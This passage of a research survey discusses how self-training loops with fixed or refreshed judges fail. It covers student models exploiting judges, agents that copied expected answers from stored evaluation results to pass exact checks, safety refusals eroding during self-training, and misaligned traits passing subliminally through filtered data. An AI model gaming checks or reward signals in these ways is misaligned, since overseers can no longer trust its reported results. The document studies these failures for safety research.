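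These results suggest that the judge's quality matters more than how far it surpasses the student, but 12 combinations were too few for Wang to separate the two effects. Size is a poor guide to quality. With the same student, late in training, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted 47% of wrong answers, an 8-billion-parameter Llama accepted 76% and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo accepted 89%.

### What to change about a fixed judge

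The smallest change is to add a separate judge for evaluation and leave the training judge as it is. Developers can then stop training when the two judges' scores diverge. The second judge should come from another model family because of the evidence on leakage, and people should read some of the answers, which is how Liu, Yu and colleagues discovered their student models' exploit. If developers keep choosing models by the second judge's score, they are also optimising against it, only more slowly.

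Training can use several fixed judges instead of one. The combined standard also stays fixed, but the developers have to decide how to resolve disagreements. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) takes this approach with reward models. A cautious version uses the lowest score, so an answer has to score well with every judge. This protects against mistakes that only some of the judges make, but not against a trick that works on all of them. It can also reject a good answer because one judge wrongly gives it a low score.

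Refreshing the judge means collecting new human verdicts on the student's latest answers and retraining on them. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their formula. If $k$ judges in turn each guide the student over a distance $d/k$, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same, the gains add up to

$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\Big(\alpha-\beta\log\frac{d}{k}\Big) = d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d) + \beta d\log k$$

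Four judges used in turn would give about 2.4 times the gain of a single judge, measured at the distance where the single judge's gain would peak. This estimate can't hold indefinitely, since it implies that unlimited refreshes would produce unlimited gain.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested refreshing the judge over four rounds, with a 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of people. The gap between the judge's scores and the gold scores narrowed each round, but gains faded after the third, and some over-optimisation remained. Training each new judge on all the verdicts so far worked best. Averaging the judges from earlier rounds was no better than using the latest one alone, although combinations of larger judges did almost as well as training on all the verdicts.

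Even with a refreshed judge, a student that had already gone wrong often failed to recover if it continued from the previous round, as nearly all the self-improvement loops in earlier sections do. The safest procedure was to restart the student from its original supervised version each round. The models were also very small, with 410 million parameters for the student and at most 160 million for the judge.

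A refreshed judge is no longer a fixed oracle, so its scores from different rounds aren't comparable. The stable element is now the people who supply the verdicts, and those verdicts have to cover a wide enough range of cases. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge that matched human labels 80% of the time on the 15 software directories used to tune it, but only 51.9% of the time on the full suite of 54 repositories.

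The judge can also keep learning if its training is tied to tasks with exact checks. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, Moonshot AI, 2025), a report on a large open-weight model, describes this approach. The model acts as the judge, comparing its own answers to open-ended requests against written criteria, and results from tasks with checkable answers keep updating its judgment. The judge is no longer frozen or external, so only the exact checks stay fixed. The approach depends on skill at judging mathematics or code carrying over to judging advice and essays. The self-verification experiments of Chen, Wang and colleagues didn't test whether it does.

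The checks also need protection. In early runs described in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, agents with access to the file system found stored results from previous evaluations and copied the expected answer from them. Their answers passed an exact comparison with the key even though the agents hadn't done the task.

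## Changes in values and safety behaviour under self-training

A judge that checks only whether an answer is correct or helpful does not measure a model's other habits, such as refusing dangerous requests or admitting uncertainty. Training a model on its own output might change these habits even if nobody wants that. Pope and two collaborators set out this concern in a 2023 research agenda, "Supervising AIs Improving AIs".

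The agenda gives the example of a model with a slight bias against a demographic group, which cleans its own training data by deleting text it considers factually implausible. It deletes too much of the favourable text about that group, so the next model is more biased and deletes more. The agenda predicts that any mild preference or belief could grow in this way, and calls the gradual loss of a model's intended values over many rounds "value drift". Training usually rewards a model for satisfying people in a single interaction, with no signal that keeps its values stable from round to round. One proposed remedy is to anchor the model to stable external references, which is close to using a fixed oracle. The agenda doesn't measure any of these mechanisms.

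### Safety before and after self-training

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) measured the safety of four Absolute Zero models before and after self-training. The judge during self-training was a Python interpreter, which is fixed and exact. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each model handled safely. For RedCode-Gen, which asks for malicious code, it shows the percentage that the model clearly refused.

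| Starting model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | RedCode-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64.0 → 59.5 | 59.0 → 56.3 | 75.4 → 69.2 | – |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 64.8 → 57.0 | 70.3 → 58.7 | 78.2 → 70.8 | – |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 70.5 → 63.5 | 70.0 → 59.3 | 82.1 → 72.7 | 31.3 → 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 66.5 → 60.8 | 55.3 → 45.0 | 73.4 → 67.7 | 32.5 → 5.0 |

Every score fell. The smallest drop on HarmBench was only 18 of 400 answers, but SALAD-Bench has about 21,000 requests, too many for sampling error to explain a drop of six to nine points. When the researchers repeated the training of the two 7-billion-parameter models and tested them every ten steps, safety declined gradually over 200 steps.

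Some of the drop may reflect models becoming more capable rather than more willing to comply. HEx-PHI counts any answer short of full compliance as safe, so a model that tries to comply but does it badly is scored as safe until it becomes more capable. The RedCode-Gen result is harder to explain this way, because that benchmark counts only clear refusals, and the smaller Coder model went from about 50 refusals in 160 requests to one. But these were base models that refused fewer than a third of the requests to begin with, so the experiment provides little evidence about how robust proper safety training is.

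In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, Liu, Fu and Ho (2026) self-trained three small instruction-tuned models on mathematics or code. The models refused 96% to 99% of harmful requests before training, but only 70% to 75% after 500 steps. Small tests can produce false alarms, and Xu and colleagues found that a ten-point fall in refusals on a ten-prompt test was a measurement artefact. Liu and colleagues used 520 prompts and saw a drop of about 25 points in all three models, which is too large and consistent to dismiss in the same way.

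Shao and colleagues also tried to repair one of their models with a short round of safety training, which raised its HarmBench score from 59.5% to 62.75%. They call this a partial recovery, but the score is only five answers short of the original 64%, which is too small a gap to tell a partial recovery from a full one.

Self-improvement can weaken refusals without changing the model's weights. A 480-billion-parameter Qwen coding agent refused 99.4% of the RedCode-Gen requests at first, but only 54.4% once its prompt included strategies it had distilled from earlier, harmless programming work.

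### Drift with no judge at all

In self-distillation, a model learns to answer without some extra text as it would have answered with that text in its prompt. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) did this repeatedly, without a judge, on 20 harmful requests that the models initially refused or answered safely. The extra text was a harmless cue, such as the word "Excellent". Each training step moved the model's word probabilities towards those it gave with the cue present, and the updated model then supplied the target for the next step.

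On SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 other harmful requests, Qwen3 14B's compliance rose from 31% to 97%, and Phi-4 14B's from 26% to 94%. Adding the cue to a prompt didn't make the original models more compliant, so the change came from repeated training rather than from copying a visible effect of the cue. A cue telling the model not to help caused no such rise. Replacing the fixed cue with a simulated user who praised the model's refusals still raised Qwen's compliance to as much as 64%.

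These figures are close to a worst case. They come from the point in training at which the models were most misaligned, and the training set was tiny and consisted entirely of harmful requests. Randomly chosen harmless prompts had no such effect. Some harmless prompts did, but the researchers found them through a search guided by an already misaligned model. The experiment shows that refusals can collapse without any reward for compliance, but an ordinary self-training loop is much less likely to meet these conditions.

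### When traits fade and when they grow

The main evidence against automatic amplification comes from Roe, Sanderson and colleagues' *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026). They gave models one of seven traits, including sycophancy, misanthropy and a superstitious optimism they call "lucky". They then trained each generation on its predecessor's output, starting each time from a fresh copy of the initial model. GPT-4o-mini scored the trait's strength from 1 to 100, and they counted a rise of at least 15 points by the fourth generation or later as amplification.

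Traits mostly persisted or faded. Only 12 of the 270 runs that trained on free-standing documents amplified a trait. In conversations, the lucky trait grew when the researchers used 24 examples to create it, but faded when they used 26. They repeated one of the successful runs ten times with new random seeds, and the growth never recurred. When traits grew, the text usually deteriorated, in one case into a string of lucky emojis.

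DPO was the exception. In each round, the current model's answers counted as the better ones and the initial model's as the worse ones, to imitate users who always prefer the latest version. When each round continued from the last, traits grew under a wide range of settings, and the text often remained coherent. The formula from Pan and colleagues for the ideal DPO student explains the pressure. With the previous model $\pi_{t-1}$ as both the reference and the source of winning answers, and the initial model $\pi_0$ as the source of losing ones, the target satisfies

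$$\log\frac{\pi_t(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)} = \Big(1+\frac{1}{\beta}\Big)\log\frac{\pi_{t-1}(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)} + \text{a constant for each prompt}$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, each round would multiply any existing difference from the initial model by 11.

Restarting from the initial model in every round mostly stopped the growth. The formula doesn't predict this, because with a restart the factor is still $1/\beta$, or 10. The more likely reason is that real training stops far short of its target, so a continuing loop adds each round's partial movement to the last, while a restart discards it.

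Most of the DPO loops in earlier sections continue training the previous round's model, so the reassuring results from runs that start fresh each round don't apply to them. These loops do have a judge that can protect against the latest model's habits, but only against those it scores poorly.

### Traits hidden in unrelated data

Cloud, Le and colleagues showed in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) that filtering the training data can fail to stop a bad trait from spreading. They instructed a teacher model, GPT-4.1 nano, to love owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed every output that wasn't a correctly formatted list, then trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining examples. This student model named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

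Harmful traits also transferred. When the teacher had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code, students trained on its filtered numbers gave misaligned answers to nearly 10% of open-ended questions, compared with less than 1% for control models. Transfer generally required the teacher and student to start from the same model. It occurred between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which share their initial weights.

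Cloud and colleagues also prove a theorem that helps to explain this. If a teacher is one small training step away from a starting model, then a student that begins at the same starting model and takes a small step towards imitating the teacher, on any data at all, can't move away from the teacher's goal. A simplified version fits in a few lines. Let $\Delta$ be the teacher's change in weights, and let the matrix $J$ describe how the model's outputs on the training data respond to small changes in its weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$. Reducing the squared difference moves the student's weights in the direction $J^{\top}J\Delta$, and

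$$\Delta \cdot J^{\top}J\Delta = \lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student's step therefore never points against the teacher's, even if the data is only numbers. If the student and teacher started from different models, the product would contain two different matrices and could be negative. The theorem covers only tiny steps and allows the effect to be zero, so it doesn't predict how strong the transfer will be in practice.

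The strength of subliminal learning varies widely across models and preferences. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) reproduced the effect in Qwen2.5-7B. When the teacher's favourite politician was Donald Trump, students trained on numbers it generated named him in about 78% of answers, compared with 0.06% for a control student. The effect was weaker in Gemma and almost absent in Ministral. For some animals, including elephants and dogs, Qwen became less likely to name the animal after training on numbers from a teacher that loved it.

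Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, are more sceptical. LoRA is a common method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. In their tests, the effect was strongest with a moderate number of added weights and disappeared when they trained the whole model. The effect also depended on context. One student named the wolf in 50% of its answers under the system prompt used in training, but in 13% without it, close to the original model's 9%. They found no effect in Llama 3.1.

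However, a trait can persist in a model's activations even when it no longer shows in its behaviour. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) passed a preference for owls through ten generations of Qwen2.5-7B, starting each from a fresh copy and training it only on numbers generated by its predecessor. The first model mentioned owls in every test answer, the next in 56%, and the tenth in 21%, while the untreated model never did. Without the usual system prompt, the tenth model never mentioned owls either, but its activations were still shifted towards the trait. The researchers chose two of their three chains because those teachers produced plenty of usable data, so the rate of decay may not be typical.

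A self-training loop always meets the shared-origin condition, because each round's model descends from the last. Its traits won't necessarily grow, since a model that imitates its immediate predecessor has little new to acquire. Traits persisted or decayed in both Roe and colleagues' fresh starts and Vo and colleagues' chains. If developers find an unwanted trait in round 5 and try to remove it by training the original model on filtered answers from round 5, they may bring some of it back.

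Using an unrelated model as the teacher reduces the risk that its traits pass to the student, but doesn't remove it. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites work in which traits passed between different models when the prompts covered a broad range of subjects, as they do in a general-purpose loop.

### Traits in a judge's scores

A judge can pass a trait to a student model without writing anything for the student to read. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026), small student models wrote lists of invented words or numbers, and a judge built from the student's own starting model scored them. The judges were instructed to love different animals, such as elephants. In 17 of 48 set-ups, 80 training steps measurably moved the student's preferences towards its judge's animal.

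The shifts were small. A typical one changed the relative likelihood of two animals' names by about 7%, and in several set-ups the student still named the same animal. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from another model family. Its scores still changed the student, but not detectably towards the trait. This result is a reason, besides different blind spots, to take an oracle from a different family, but the models tested had fewer than two billion parameters.

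### What an oracle would have to judge

Even a perfectly consistent judge gives no signal on honesty if it scores only helpfulness. Suppose a user asks whether a museum opens on Tuesdays and the student doesn't know. It could admit this or guess confidently. If the judge scores both answers equally, the ideal update leaves the odds between them unchanged, so nothing corrects a shift caused by training on other prompts. If the confident guess scores just 0.1 higher, then with $\beta = 0.1$ each round multiplies its odds by $e$, and three rounds with a moving reference multiply them by about 20.

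Keeping a model's values steady during self-training requires a reliable judge, prompts that test those values, and judging criteria that explicitly name them. Absolute Zero's programming tasks, for example, contained no harmful requests, so they did not test whether the model would refuse them. Honesty is especially difficult to judge, because a judge that sees only the answer can check whether it is true but not whether the model believed it.

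Self-training can improve safety when the loop selects for it. In *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?* (2026), a loop that optimised for both safety and helpfulness raised small models' safety scores on harmful prompts by 41% on average, while helpfulness fell by 9%. *ThinkSafe* (2026) trained reasoning models on their own refusals. The models then gave harmful answers 4.5% of the time, compared with 11.5% for another method using the same prompts.

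Constitutional AI, which Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2022, is the best-known early attempt to put such values into words. The model criticised and rewrote its own answers according to a short list of written principles, then trained on the revisions. In a second stage, a language model used the same principles to compare pairs of answers, and its choices trained a reward model that guided reinforcement learning. People still judged helpfulness, but the principles replaced human labels for harmlessness.

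Anthropic's current constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, is much longer than its predecessor. It explains the reasons for the values it sets out, including a high standard of honesty, and Claude models use it to write training data and rank possible answers.

Written principles have fixed wording, but a model still has to interpret them. When a model judges its own outputs, its interpretation of "honest" or "harmful" can shift along with its behaviour. A frozen external judge avoids that shift, though the model being trained can exploit the judge's misinterpretations.

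Principles also cover only the values that somebody thought to include. Pope and his collaborators therefore propose comparing the model before and after training without deciding in advance what to look for. A program would group similar answers from both versions, and another model would label the groups. If 90% of the answers in a group labelled "positive statements about geese" came from the newer version, developers would learn that training had made the model write more positively about geese, a change no safety benchmark would have tested for.
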